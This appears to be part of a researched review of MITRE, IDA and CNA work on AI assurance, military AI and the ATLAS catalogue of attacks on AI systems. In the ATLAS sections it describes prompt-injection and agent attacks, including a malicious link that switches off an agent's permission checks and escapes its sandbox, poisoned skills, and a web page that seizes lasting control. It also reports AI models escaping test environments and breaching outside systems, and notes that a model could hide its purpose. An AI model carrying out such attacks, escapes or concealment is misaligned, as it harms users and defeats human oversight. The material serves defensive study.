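But MITRE could gain work from its own recommendations, even though it has no product to sell. It runs an AI Assurance and Discovery Lab in McLean, Virginia, which Robbins and colleagues hoped would become a template for other labs. It also operates the federal health research center sponsored by NIH's parent department, so it would be an obvious candidate to help run a new lab. Other contributors to NIH's pilot report (2026) came from universities, Massachusetts General Hospital and Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which makes it less likely that MITRE invented the problem.

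None of these pilots shows that assured systems fail less often than others. To find out, researchers would have to count failures after deployment in similar systems with and without assurance. Even then, a simple comparison could mislead, because agencies would probably apply assurance to their riskiest systems first. A related effort to measure whether AI standards work is also at an early stage. A 2026 report published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) only outlines a possible approach.

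Robbins and colleagues acknowledge that the science of assurance is young and that there is no standard way to match the amount of assurance to the stakes. The robot case still gives reason to expect some benefit, because the team found and addressed two serious hazards while the machine was a prototype. It is unknown how large the benefit is, or whether it justifies the cost for an ordinary office tool.

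### The advice before the 2024 election

MITRE published its main proposal for regulating AI, *A Sensible Regulatory Framework for AI Security*, in June 2023, several months after ChatGPT made the subject urgent in Washington. It covers AI as a component of a larger system, AI that increases what a person can do, and AI that acts on its own. For components, MITRE wanted regulators to require an "assurance case" before deployment. An assurance case states what a system will and will not do, presents the evidence, and argues that it is sufficient. That argument makes the assurance case more demanding in one respect than the later Assurance Plan, whose 13 components do not include one.

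MITRE opposed creating a single agency to license AI. It wanted existing regulators to extend their rules instead, as the Food and Drug Administration could do for AI in medical software. It also proposed that penalties for misusing AI rise with the harm caused, and that systems keep enough records for investigators to establish who did what.

MITRE judged that a malicious autonomous AI system was less likely in the near term than a malicious person using AI. It reasoned that both would have to attack through the same interfaces and software flaws as a human hacker, so strengthening power grids and other critical systems would help against either. This advice is sound but incomplete, because an AI agent that already has its user's passwords does not need to break in.

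MITRE also rejected limits on access to computing power, partly because new techniques were reducing the need for it. It cited LoRA, a technique that makes it cheaper to adapt an existing model but not to train a new one from scratch, which MITRE itself said cost millions of dollars. Its stronger objection was that limits observed by only some countries could give the others an advantage.

MITRE openly favored regulation at this point. *A sensible approach to AI regulation* (Clancy, 2023), adapted from the framework by one of its authors, called for baseline regulations for AI assurance and warned against waiting long. When NIST asked for advice on carrying out President Biden's executive order on AI, MITRE (2024) recommended a flexible, risk-based approach like the one NIST already used for cybersecurity.

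MITRE's *Assuring AI Security and Safety Through AI Regulation* (2024), a memo written that July for the winner of the year's presidential election, contains nine recommendations and a timetable. Within six months, the new president would issue an executive order requiring AI systems to be auditable. Developers would have to disclose what data they trained on and which foundation models they built on. Within a year, the government would secure more money for alignment research. A National AI Center of Excellence would coordinate the effort and do its own research. The recommendations appear under the heading "Data-Driven Recommendations", but the memo presents no data, and the four works it lists are all MITRE's.

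As in 2023, MITRE opposed restricting progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people in most intellectual work. It had argued in the framework that restrictions would also block benefits and would be hard to enforce worldwide. Funding alignment research while leaving AGI research unrestricted works only if alignment research keeps up with AGI research. MITRE proposed rules for containing risky research, modeled on laboratory biosafety levels, but didn't specify a point at which the research should stop.

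### What survived into 2025

President Trump ordered an AI Action Plan in January 2025, and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) invited suggestions. MITRE (2025) replied on March 13 with a paper mostly about speeding up AI development and adoption. On May 29, MITRE (2025) answered another OSTP request about the national plan for AI research.

| July 2024 memo | March 2025 response | May 2025 response |
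|---|---|---|
| Require an assurance process and plans | Promote assurance as an aid to adoption | Fund research on the four steps |
| Executive order on auditability | Develop audit standards, with no order | Absent |
| Disclosure of training data and foundation models | Absent; general support for transparency | Absent |
| Fund alignment research | Absent | Absent |
| Do not limit progress toward AGI | No stated position; push research beyond current commercial models | No stated position; develop new kinds of model |
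| National AI Center of Excellence | Federal Frontier Labs | Federal Frontier Labs and a network of assurance labs |
| Monitor adversaries' AI and test US systems by attacking them | Monitoring kept | Both kept, in very similar words |
| Share reports of AI incidents | Kept | Kept |
| Review plans for protecting critical infrastructure | National strategy for responding to AI incidents | Protect research facilities |
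| Separate legitimate research from misuse in law | Kept | Absent |
| Assurance requirements for each sector | Minimal, targeted rules | Oversight by existing sector regulators |

MITRE kept assurance in its advice but gave it a different purpose. In 2024 it wanted the government to require assurance plans so that AI would meet safety and performance standards. In March 2025 it described assurance as a way to "turbocharge industry innovation" with a minimal federal role. It also recommended legal protection for early adopters and warned against risk aversion.

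MITRE had intended the national center to develop AI, spread lessons among regulators and improve assurance methods. Renamed the Federal Frontier Labs, the proposal focused instead on bringing together companies, universities and government data to build more advanced AI for science, defense and intelligence. In May, MITRE restored some of the original purpose by suggesting that a network of assurance labs could work with the Federal Frontier Labs.

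The 2025 papers no longer presented alignment as a research field, though the May response recommended assurance research to help systems "exhibit intended behaviors". The word "align" remained common, but usually in connection with national interests or federal missions. MITRE still expressed concern about autonomous AI, but in a different form. It proposed test facilities that would warn of advances in AI's intelligence and its capacity for autonomous effects, with the stated aim of helping the United States outpace its adversaries.

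### Why the advice changed

One explanation is that OSTP asked different questions. MITRE chose regulation as the subject of its 2024 memo. The 2025 request for the Action Plan, as MITRE describes it, concerned how to sustain American dominance in AI and avoid unnecessarily burdensome requirements, so a reply would naturally spend more time on computing power and skilled workers. The later request concerned research, so MITRE had little reason to mention an executive order on auditability. MITRE had also favored flexible rules under Biden, so not everything in the 2025 papers was new.

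The questions do not explain why MITRE left out alignment, though. A request for federal research priorities was an ideal place to ask for alignment funding, and MITRE knew that the plan was also supposed to improve national security and promote human flourishing. The March response did discuss auditability, so MITRE had not dismissed it as irrelevant, but the response kept it only as a goal and dropped the order. MITRE had also meant the 2024 memo for the administration that took office in 2025, whichever party won.

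The other explanation is that MITRE adjusted its advice to suit the people it depends on. OSTP does not sponsor any of MITRE's centers, but the agencies that do are part of the same administration. MITRE was also vulnerable that spring and announced layoffs about three weeks after the March response. A change of staff is a less likely cause, because Katie Enos, who co-wrote the 2023 framework, was one of two contacts for the May 2025 response.

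Both explanations are probably partly right. The questions explain most of the new subjects, while the wish to be heard by a new administration better explains the omissions. This doesn't necessarily mean anyone pressured MITRE. An adviser who believes a president will never order audits may ask for audit standards instead, as a request more likely to be granted. But the 2025 papers don't show whether MITRE still believed in mandatory disclosure when it stopped asking for it.

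The recommendations MITRE made to both administrations are a better guide to its settled views. Even these need some care, because several would create demand for work MITRE already does, such as running assurance labs and cataloguing attacks on AI. Its support for oversight by existing regulators is more persuasive because it brings MITRE no obvious new work.

### The policy center and the search for results

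Much of this advice came from the Center for Data-Driven Policy, which MITRE (2020) set up to bring nonpartisan evidence into policymaking. The policy center was never one of MITRE's six FFRDCs, so its advice came from MITRE as a company rather than in response to a sponsor's request. MITRE still cited its FFRDC work as one reason to trust the policy center's impartiality.

The policy center led the March 2025 response but has been largely absent from public view since. Its executive director, David Powner, took a post at GAO in 2025, according to the National Academy of Public Administration's *David Powner*, although the same page still lists his MITRE job as current. MITRE's current page on its policy work, *Policy and Thought Leadership*, does not mention the center. In April 2026, MITRE (2026) put a new vice president of communications and external affairs in charge of engagement with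 policymakers. However, MITRE's staff biography *Beverly Ortega Babers* still lists her as the center's director of domestic policy. MITRE may have closed the center, absorbed it into another office or simply stopped promoting it.

MITRE's later advice is narrower. The proposed NIH lab would serve medical researchers. *Activating the National Vision for Science*, a MITRE newsletter from August 2026, endorses the premise of a White House report on science and offers MITRE as a partner. Neither the lab proposal nor the newsletter repeats the 2024 call for an auditability order or disclosure of training data.

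The 2025 recommendations are hard to trace to any government act, partly because MITRE allowed OSTP to reuse the text without attribution. Federal policy was clearly moving away from new mandates. In September 2025, OSTP (2025) asked the public which federal rules unnecessarily hindered AI. NIH's page on the proposed assurance lab, last reviewed in April 2026, still describes the lab as a recommendation.

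The nearest match to MITRE's proposals is a pair of centers that NIST launched in December 2025. MITRE (2025) announced that it would operate both, one to raise manufacturing productivity with AI and the other to protect critical infrastructure from cyberthreats. They resemble the partnerships MITRE had proposed in March, when its suggested priorities included manufacturing and cybersecurity. But MITRE had chosen those priorities partly to fit the administration's, so the influence could have run in either direction.

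## MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems

MITRE also runs ATLAS, a free public catalogue of ways to attack AI systems. It gives each attack method a name and a number, so that people defending different systems can tell whether they face the same problem. An assurance team can use it when listing what might go wrong. ATLAS is unusual for an organization that depends on government contracts, because banks, security firms and technology companies pay for much of its expansion.

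### How the catalogue is built

MITRE modeled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computers and networks. In both, a tactic is the attacker's goal at one stage of an attack, such as stealing passwords, and a technique is a way of achieving it. A mitigation is a measure that can stop a technique from working. A case study breaks one attack down into the techniques the attacker used.

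ATLAS has 16 tactics, 14 of them borrowed from ATT&CK, according to *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide from the security training company CyberDefenders. The other two concern the AI model. "AI Model Access" covers the levels of access an attacker can gain, from sending the model questions over the internet to holding a full copy. "AI Attack Staging" covers preparation, such as building an imitation of the model to practice attacks on.

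In 2020, Microsoft's red team, whose job is to play the attacker, targeted an internal model that handed out cloud computing resources. The team queried the model until it could build a working copy, found inputs that the copy handled badly, and used them to make the real model approve resources it should have denied. The team never touched the model's code, so a defender watching only for conventional break-ins could easily have missed the attack.

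Each technique also carries one of three maturity labels, which MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines:

- **Feasible**: researchers have made the technique work in a study.
- **Demonstrated**: a red team or other researchers have made it work against a realistic AI system.
- **Realized**: a real attacker has used it.

Liaghati and Baker (2024), who then led ATLAS and the MITRE center that helps develop it, describe a real attack in which two people in China fooled a facial recognition system with fake video of other people's faces, got into a local government's tax system and stole $77 million. They contrast this with Morris II, a worm that researchers built to spread between AI email assistants by hiding instructions in automatic replies.

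The labels help a security team decide what to work on first, but they are coarse. A technique that one gang used once and one that criminals use every day would both count as realized.

### From 30 techniques to about 100

Microsoft and MITRE released the first version of ATLAS in October 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, with contributions from 11 organizations including IBM, Nvidia and Bosch. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) reported a notable increase in attacks on commercial machine learning systems over four years. MITRE relaunched the matrix as ATLAS in 2021, and MITRE (2021) gives the counts for the June 2021 release. The November 2025 figures below come from Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, which cites MITRE's change log, and the May 2026 figures come from CyberDefenders.

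| Release | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 30 | 17 | 13 |
| November 2025 | 84 | 56 | 42 |
| May 2026 | about 101 | about 69 | 57 |

Some sources, including the certification body EC-Council, give a single figure of 170 techniques for 2026. This figure includes sub-techniques, which are narrower versions of a technique. EC-Council also counts 35 mitigations.

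The catalogue's totals reflect MITRE's effort to document attacks as well as the danger from them. Vectra AI reports that the catalogue grew from 66 techniques to 84 between October and November 2025, and attackers surely did not invent all 18 of the added techniques in that month.

Many of the recent additions to ATLAS concern AI agents, which use a model to take actions such as sending email or running programs. An attacker who fools an agent may be able to delete a folder or steal a password, rather than just get a bad answer as with a chatbot. In 2025 MITRE added its first 14 techniques and sub-techniques for agents, working with Zenity, a company that sells agent security. MITRE also renamed an existing technique about chatbot plug-ins to cover any tool an agent can use.

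MITRE now updates the catalogue monthly. In late 2024 it was still asking for contributions to major updates released twice a year. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that the phase of work ending in April 2026 added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, more than 10 mitigations and more than 20 case studies.

ATLAS still covers less than ATT&CK, especially on detecting attacks. In October 2026, ATT&CK's section on company networks had 227 techniques, 479 sub-techniques and 703 detection strategies, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). *A Threat-Informed Community is Necessary for Defense to Function* (Sundar, 2026) describes identifying the data and methods needed to detect attacks as a 2026 goal for ATLAS.

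### The OpenClaw investigation

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that people can run on their own computers and use through apps such as WhatsApp and Slack. It spread quickly in early 2026, and security researchers soon found ways to attack it. MITRE (2026) published an investigation of four cases on February 9, six days after the date of the most recent one.

In the case dated February 1, a researcher found that an attacker could take over the computer running OpenClaw if its user clicked one malicious link. The attack took milliseconds. MITRE's report has an entry for each main step:

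| What the attacker does | Tactic | Technique |
|---|---|---|
| Gets the user to open a link | Execution | User Execution: Malicious Link |
| Changes the agent's settings so that it stops asking for permission | Defense Evasion | Modify AI Agent Configuration |
| Gets out of the isolated environment the agent runs in | Privilege Escalation | Escape to Host |

Classifying the attack this way separates the flaw from the method. The flaw affects particular versions of OpenClaw and has its own number in MITRE's public list of software vulnerabilities. The method could work against another agent with different code, so a company that has never installed OpenClaw can still ask whether its own agent can switch off its safety settings.

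But in this case the report listed the mitigations for all three techniques as "still under investigation". A defender reading it that February could check for the flawed versions, but otherwise learned more about the threats than about how to stop them.

The other three cases yielded more advice. In one, a researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet and could read the passwords stored behind them. In another, researchers hid malicious instructions in a "skill", an add-on that users share. They exploited flaws to make it look trustworthy, and it passed 4,000 downloads within an hour. In the last, the security company HiddenLayer built a web page that gave an attacker lasting remote control of an agent that read it.

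MITRE traced these attacks to a few design choices. OpenClaw stored text from a random web page in the same memory as its owner's commands, without marking which was which. The same agent read untrusted material and ran powerful commands, and it could delete files without approval. MITRE's suggested mitigations address these choices by limiting what the agent may do, separating its parts, protecting its memory, and having a person approve risky actions.

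The report's claims about likelihood are weaker. MITRE drew a graph of all four attacks to find their common steps, which included hidden instructions and changes to the agent's settings, and suggested that defenders start with those steps. But four cases is a small sample, and all four came from researchers rather than criminals. Researchers tend to look where they are likely to find something new, so the common steps may partly reflect what interested them that month.

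The report also counts seven techniques as new and "unique to OpenClaw", but it describes every technique it covers as already demonstrated or used elsewhere. These claims can't both be quite right. The second is more useful for a shared catalogue, because a technique needs a common name only if it affects more than one product.

### Who pays for it

Much of the work on ATLAS comes through the Secure AI project, which began in June 2024 at MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense. The center grew out of ATT&CK. MITRE operates it as a nonprofit research consortium funded by private members, mostly large organizations with their own security teams.

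The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *2025 Impact Report* lists Secure AI as the largest project in the center's history, with 17 members. The center's members propose ideas, choose which projects to join, and supply money and staff. An advisory council helps set the center's strategy. It consists of one nonprofit and companies such as Bank of America, JPMorgan Chase, Microsoft, CrowdStrike and Fortinet. The report does not give the amount each member pays.

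The companies also bring knowledge that MITRE would struggle to get on its own. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) describes some early contributions. The bank Standard Chartered warned that attackers could alter a model if they got hold of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Verizon pointed to a prolific public source of jailbreaks, which are ways to get a model to break its rules. Intel pressed for better logging of who uses a model.

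The center's membership is explicitly non-governmental, and the FFRDC rules don't cover it. The usual case for trusting MITRE therefore doesn't extend to ATLAS, which companies finance and help to steer.

ATLAS is free, and anyone can propose a change. MITRE ties its entries to published research or documented incidents, so a security company would find it hard to add an invented threat. The members' interests also differ. A firm that sells defenses benefits from a longer list of threats, while a bank that has to buy those defenses would rather have a short, accurate list.

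Bias is more likely to enter through what the members choose to study. HiddenLayer was a member of Secure AI in 2024 and did the research behind one of the four OpenClaw cases. Zenity helped write the entries for the kind of attack it sells protection against. These companies may be involved simply because they know the subject, but they have little commercial reason to study problems they cannot sell a fix for.

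Most of the companies that train the best-known models are missing from the list of 16 organizations that Cunningham and Dotter thank for the latest phase. The list includes Microsoft but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which probably hold some of the best records of attacks on the most capable models.

### Sharing incidents, and a contest to find new ones

Many companies would rather not publish details of attacks on them. In October 2024, MITRE launched AI Incident Sharing, a website where anyone can report an attack or accident involving an AI system (MITRE, 2024). MITRE stores the reports in a protected database, removes identifying details and shares the results with a group of trusted organizations. An organization that submits a report is considered for membership. MITRE already runs a similar exchange for aviation safety.

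Confidentiality should encourage companies to report, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the scheme works. MITRE's launch announcement, its 2025 plans and the May 2026 account of Secure AI don't give the number of reports received. The public case studies therefore remain the main evidence of what attackers do, and they over-represent incidents that someone was willing to talk about.

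One of the largest public cases is ShadowRay. Ray is software for running AI workloads across many machines, and one of its components let people submit jobs without checking whether they had permission. Developers disagreed over whether this was a flaw or a feature, so security scans did not flag it. For seven months, unknown attackers stole data and used the victims' computers to mine cryptocurrency. Colter and colleagues put the cost of the hijacked machines and computing time at almost $1 billion, while Liaghati and Baker put the damage at more than $1 billion. The attackers exploited the missing permission check, which ordinary security practice might have fixed, and did not need to fool a model.

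MITRE also plans to generate new cases through a contest, the AI Breach Challenge, which it is organizing with Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT). It is due to take place in Arlington, Virginia, on December 16 and 17, 2026. Teams of two to four will have 24 hours to attack an AI agent that handles email, calendars and contacts in a simulated office. They may use AI tools as long as people lead the work. Entry is free and requires no experience, but teams must attend in person and pay their own way. These details come from a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *NICTと米MITRE、AIエージェントの弱点探す競技会を12月に米国で 初回はメール代行AI* (2026).

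Some of the contestants' attacks will very likely succeed. In an earlier public contest, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models, and NIST reports that at least one attempt succeeded against every model. Learning which defenses held up, and for how long, would be more useful than learning that some attacks succeeded. NICT lists the limits of existing defenses among the things it wants to find out, but the organizers have said only that they may publish a report.

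### Who uses ATLAS

Companies use ATLAS. OpenClaw's developers organized their own draft security analysis, *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, around it. ThreatConnect's *CAL 3.15.4 Release Notes* describe an update that moved a commercial security product to a newer version of the catalogue. The consultancy Thoughtworks was more reserved, rating the catalogue "Assess" in *MITRE ATLAS* (2026). It suggested using the catalogue to support threat modeling because teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise.

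There is less evidence that governments use ATLAS. Liaghati and Baker counted more than 150 organizations "engaged in ATLAS" in 2024, but that phrase could include organizations that contributed case studies and those that only read the website. They also listed a NATO research group that planned to use ATLAS. The examples they gave of US agencies adopting a MITRE framework, including the FBI, were for ATT&CK. NICT uses a MITRE framework of tactics and techniques to evaluate language models, though this may also be ATT&CK.

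Much of the public commentary on ATLAS comes from companies that sell security products or training, and they have more reason to promote the catalogue than to criticize it. Some use it to score their own products. Gray Swan's *MITRE ATLAS Coverage Map* (2026) reports that the company's products directly cover 83% of "key techniques" but only six of the 14 additions for agents. Gray Swan deserves some credit for publishing the lower figure. Still, a company could claim that its product covers a technique even if the product catches one crude version of the attack and misses ten others.

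MITRE's center has run into this problem with ATT&CK. The blog where *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) announced the OpenClaw report also features a case study in which high coverage of techniques masked gaps in the defenses. Buyers have at least as much reason to be suspicious of a vendor's ATLAS score, since the catalogue is newer and contains less about detection.

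### When there is no attacker

ATLAS describes what people do to AI systems, so it fits poorly when the AI system is the attacker. In 2026, two models escaped their isolated test environments during an OpenAI evaluation and broke into the AI company Hugging Face, according to Forkast. Three of Anthropic's Claude models later breached outside systems during another evaluation. In September 2026, *Researchers link more cyberattacks to OpenAI agent swarm* (Deutscher, 2026) reported on further attacks tied to AI agents.

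The catalogue would still help an investigator describe some of what happened. For example, ATLAS already lists a technique for escaping an isolated environment, which is the same step whoever takes it.

ATLAS doesn't explain how such an incident starts. Its tactics describe an attacker who picks a target, prepares and then gets in. A model under test is already inside the system and can start an incident without anyone tricking it. ATLAS mentions alignment as a mitigation, in which developers train a model to follow safety policies so that attackers find it harder to misuse. It has no obvious place for a model that was never well behaved.

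Several of the OpenClaw mitigations restrict what an agent does with untrusted data, which doesn't help when the harmful idea comes from the model itself. Limiting an agent's permissions and requiring a person's approval can help in either case, although a model that hid its purpose might still get a harmful step approved. A team worried about both outside attacks and the model's own misbehavior should probably start with these two measures.

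NIST's own catalogue has much the same limit, because it also starts from an attacker. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin 2026), a draft from that November, sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, and by the stage of a system's life at which they happen. It is more useful than ATLAS for settling what terms mean, but less useful for following a particular attack from step to step.

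MITRE is also expanding ATLAS to cover people who use AI to attack ordinary systems. Sundar's roadmap for 2026 includes identifying such behavior. Davison (2026) reports in *What Anthropic learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* that Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity to see how well existing security frameworks hold up.

The incident-sharing site comes closer to covering models that misbehave on their own, because it accepts accidents as well as attacks. In *Secure AI with Threat-Informed Defense*, Sundar (2025) promised to circulate information about "attacks and failures". A company could report a misbehaving agent there today, but only MITRE and the trusted group would see the report unless someone turned it into a public case. NIST has published separate guidance on rogue agents. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents.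 What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) criticizes that guidance for leaving the victims exposed.

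## Military AI studied by the Institute for Defense Analyses and the Center for Naval Analyses

IDA and CNA, the nonprofit that runs the Center for Naval Analyses, advise the Pentagon on how to buy, test and use military AI. Both run study and analysis centers, which mostly answer questions from particular offices. The answer may be a long report, a briefing or a draft of the office's policy. In 2019, for example, the Chief of Naval Operations ordered an AI framework for the Navy Department, and CNA wrote a draft from an initial outline as a quick-response project (Lewis and Vavrichek, *An AI Framework for the Department of the Navy*, 2019).

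### What the public can see

Many of IDA's and CNA's findings on military AI are classified or open only to certain readers. The Pentagon puts a distribution statement on its technical reports, and "Statement A" means that anyone may read them. The two centers' public AI reports are an unknown fraction of their AI reports and probably not representative of them, because a center can publish a general method for testing drones much more easily than a list of flaws in a drone the Navy is about to buy.

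*Decision-Making Support to Government Leaders in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) briefly describes some of CNA's other work. CNA helped the Space Force decide which AI applications to develop first, worked on algorithms that analyze drone and satellite video in real time, and designed a way for the Pentagon to track progress toward its AI goals. The document omits how well the algorithms worked and how much progress the Pentagon had made. One of the few findings it includes is that the condition of training facilities affects retention in the Senior Reserve Officer Training Corps.

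IDA's work for the White House is also hard to trace. IDA runs the Science and Technology Policy Institute, which supports the White House science office. *Enhancing the Adoption of Artificial Intelligence*, IDA's overview of its AI services, lists research on the risks and opportunities of federal AI actions but doesn't identify which IDA centers did it or give the findings.

Outsiders can therefore judge the methods that IDA and CNA publish, but not how often their advice turns out to be right. Independent research provides little of this missing information. *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that benchmark studies tied to large language models grew from 54 in 2022 to 8,208 in 2025. A simple search found that only a small share concerned defense.

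### Generative AI, agents and command decisions

The US military struck more than 13,000 targets in its war on Iran and used AI to combine intelligence, help prioritize targets and assemble strike plans, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). The article predicts that militaries will adopt AI agents over the next few years for work ranging from maintenance to offensive cyber operations.

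IDA and CNA have published little about any of this. CNA's *Research Highlights June 2026* (2026) covers nine pieces of public work from October 2025 through March 2026, on subjects such as housing allowances and Russian military medicine. One is about drone swarms, and none is about AI in American command decisions. The newsletter is only a selection, but it would probably have included a major public study of AI in command.

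CNA has said more about the agents it builds for itself and its clients. CNA (2025) lists one that analyzes data, one that handles notices to pilots, a group that generates synthetic survey data, and one that advises on wargames. It says "robust risk mitigation strategies" ensure the agents are safe and effective, which is a strong claim about such a new technology. A wargame is a fairly safe place to find out whether an agent gives bad advice, as long as officers don't use that advice in a real plan.

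IDA also uses frontier AI in wargames. Its other services include writing benchmarks for generative AI, attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses, and studying how models arrive at their outputs. IDA presents this work as helping the government "secure AI dominance", while also offering to verify that AI systems are ready for use. An evaluator should be willing to recommend against adopting a system, but IDA's public material gives no examples of IDA doing so.

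Secrecy probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because CNA has published on an even more sensitive subject. Its *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (2023), written for the State Department, examines how the United States, Russia and China use AI in nuclear operations and how it could raise or lower the risk of nuclear war. It also recommends ways for the US government to reduce the dangers. A similar public study of AI in conventional targeting should be possible, even if it had to omit how particular systems perform.

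### Studies of Chinese and Russian military AI

Studies of foreign militaries are easier to publish when analysts work from open sources. In the drone study, Timothy Ditter and Eleanor Harvey of CNA examined Chinese writings from 2019 through 2024. They concluded that China had largely trailed the leading military powers in drone swarms but intended to develop them faster, partly because it felt threatened by American advances. They also found that the Chinese military was testing swarm technology for use in a possible invasion of Taiwan. Writings like these are better evidence of what Chinese officers want and fear than of how well their drones would work in a war.

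CNA's larger study of Russia is now mostly of historical interest because it predates the full-scale invasion of Ukraine and the spread of chatbots. *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* (Edmonds, Bendett and colleagues, 2021) surveyed civilian and military AI in the country, building on a series of biweekly newsletters. In summarizing the study, CNA warned that Russia might not be a main source of AI innovation but was still investing in AI and exploiting advances in it.

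Edmonds gave part of the reasoning in press coverage reposted as ASCF's *Algorithmic Warfare*. The leading Russian AI companies were state-sponsored, and private firms had little room to take risks, which made it harder to develop the most advanced systems. But a military can use technology it didn't invent, and the study described a Russian command system with "AI elements" that took in data on targets in real time while commanders chose how to attack them.

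### Why a fixed test plan fails for autonomous systems

Testers can try an ordinary weapon at a few ranges, speeds and temperatures, then estimate how it will perform in between. This works when few conditions matter and small changes in them have small effects. It also works for simple automation such as anti-lock brakes, which respond when a sensor reading crosses a threshold.

Testing every possible situation is impractical for machines that combine many sensors, remember what they have seen and devise their own plans. In *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, an IDA paper for the Pentagon's developmental testing office, Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) explain that the number of situations grows too fast to test, a problem known as the "state-space explosion". Twenty yes-or-no conditions make more than a million combinations, and 40 make more than a trillion.

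Testing a random sample of situations doesn't solve the problem, because nobody knows how often each situation will come up in a war. A small change in the situation can also change the machine's decision, so passing two similar tests doesn't guarantee it would pass a third in between. If the machine keeps learning after the military deploys it, the earlier test results may no longer apply.

Sparrow and colleagues also warn that machines with the same design and training are likely to share the same faults. The drones in a fleet could all make the same mistake at once, which human pilots are much less likely to do.

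Their answer begins with diagnosis. They divide a machine's decision into perceiving what is there, reasoning about it, and selecting an action. One of their examples is a 2018 accident in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was crossing the road at night. Knowing only that a car failed to stop isn't enough to fix it, because several different faults could lead to the same crash:

| Stage | Hypothetical fault | Possible fix |
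|---|---|---|
| Perception | The car doesn't detect a person | Better sensors or training data |
| Reasoning | It detects a person but expects them to wait | A better model of how people move |
| Selection | It expects a collision but brakes too late | A different rule for when to brake |

Engineers could tell these faults apart only if they recorded what the machine perceived, what it predicted and which actions it evaluated. Testers could then use the records and computer simulations to search for situations in which it makes bad decisions, instead of relying on chance to find them in the field.

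The last step is to combine all the evidence into an argument that the system is dependable, much like the assurance cases that MITRE later proposed. The Pentagon already does something similar with explosives, for which analysts must show that the chance of a catastrophic failure is below a set limit, typically one in a million. Testing alone can't show this, because it would take about three million trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate was that low.

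The comparison with explosives is a little generous to AI, because engineers understand much better why explosives go off than why a neural network makes a particular choice. Sparrow and colleagues acknowledged that recording a machine's decisions in a useful way was an unsolved problem, and that the recording equipment might not always fit within a weapon's limits on space, weight and power.

The paper's influence on the Pentagon is unclear. The testing office had already held a workshop on autonomous systems in 2015, and it held more in 2019 and 2022, according to the Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering's *Autonomous Systems*. In September 2025 it published the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook*. IDA was therefore one of several contributors to a long effort. The contracts IDA lost in 2025 were with a different testing office.

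### TOAST, a questionnaire about trust

Even a well-tested machine can cause harm if its operator trusts it too much or too little. IDA developed a nine-item questionnaire, the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST), to measure that trust. Porter and Fealing say in *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems* that it fills a gap, because until recently researchers could gauge trust only by watching how much people relied on a system.

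That overstates the gap, since researchers had been using another trust questionnaire since 2000. IDA's researchers had a better objection to the older questionnaires, which tended to be worded as if simple machines had intentions. Operators disliked this, and data quality was lower as a result.

Four of the TOAST items concern how well people understand the system, and five concern how well it performs. IDA's researchers tested the questionnaire on a military-affiliated group and a civilian group. In both, the answers fell into the two expected clusters, and scores on each cluster predicted scores on related measures.

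These results suggest that TOAST measures two distinct parts of trust. They are weaker evidence that it can predict when an operator will misuse a machine, a use Porter and Fealing recommend. People can also believe they understand a system when they don't. The scores are most useful alongside test results. If operators rate a targeting aid highly but it is often wrong, for example, they probably trust it too much.

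### CNA's safety plan for the Navy

*AI Safety* (Lewis, 2019), a CNA report sponsored by the office of the Chief of Naval Operations, argued that the Pentagon was paying too little attention to safety compared with ethics. The Pentagon was drafting ethical principles for AI and discussing whether to hire ethicists, but it had not taken similar steps on safety.

The distinction is useful because officers who agree completely about ethics can still accidentally kill civilians, fire on their own side or start a conflict. Preventing these outcomes takes engineers and people who know military operations.

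Lewis divided the risks into two groups. Bias, unpredictability and tampering can affect AI in any setting, so the Navy would need to work on them with companies and universities. Other risks, such as users trusting a decision aid too much, come from particular military uses, and the Navy could study these in its own experiments. Lewis recommended running such experiments regularly, using the results to revise how the Navy planned to fight, and making someone responsible for managing AI risks.

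Lewis also dismissed the "non-existent threat of Terminators". That was fair as a comment on killer robots from the movies, but the plan had no separate category for a system that works around its operators' restrictions, and the nearest it had was unpredictability. A new version of the plan would need such a category, since AI models broke out of their test environments in 2026.

A later, broader study, CNA (2021), used hundreds of documents by supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons to compile a list of 565 possible risks of letting machines make decisions. It grouped the risks into 13 categories for officials to consider before handing a decision to a machine. Drawing on both sides makes the list less likely to miss something important, but it contains what people worried about, which may differ from what goes wrong in practice.

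### Civilian harm and the Pentagon's 2022 plan

CNA's research on civilian harm drew on real incidents. In *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) asked how AI could protect civilians, whereas most of the debate about military AI had been about how to stop it from harming them indiscriminately.

The argument assumes that AI works best on specific, well-defined problems. "Protect civilians" is too vague, so CNA looked for the specific ways civilians are harmed. CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* reports that its analysts examined more than 2,000 incidents from 20 years of military operations and found that each involved at least one of 12 such "pathways". For example, if crews tend to miss people who walk into a target area after a strike is approved, software that monitors the video could alert the crew.

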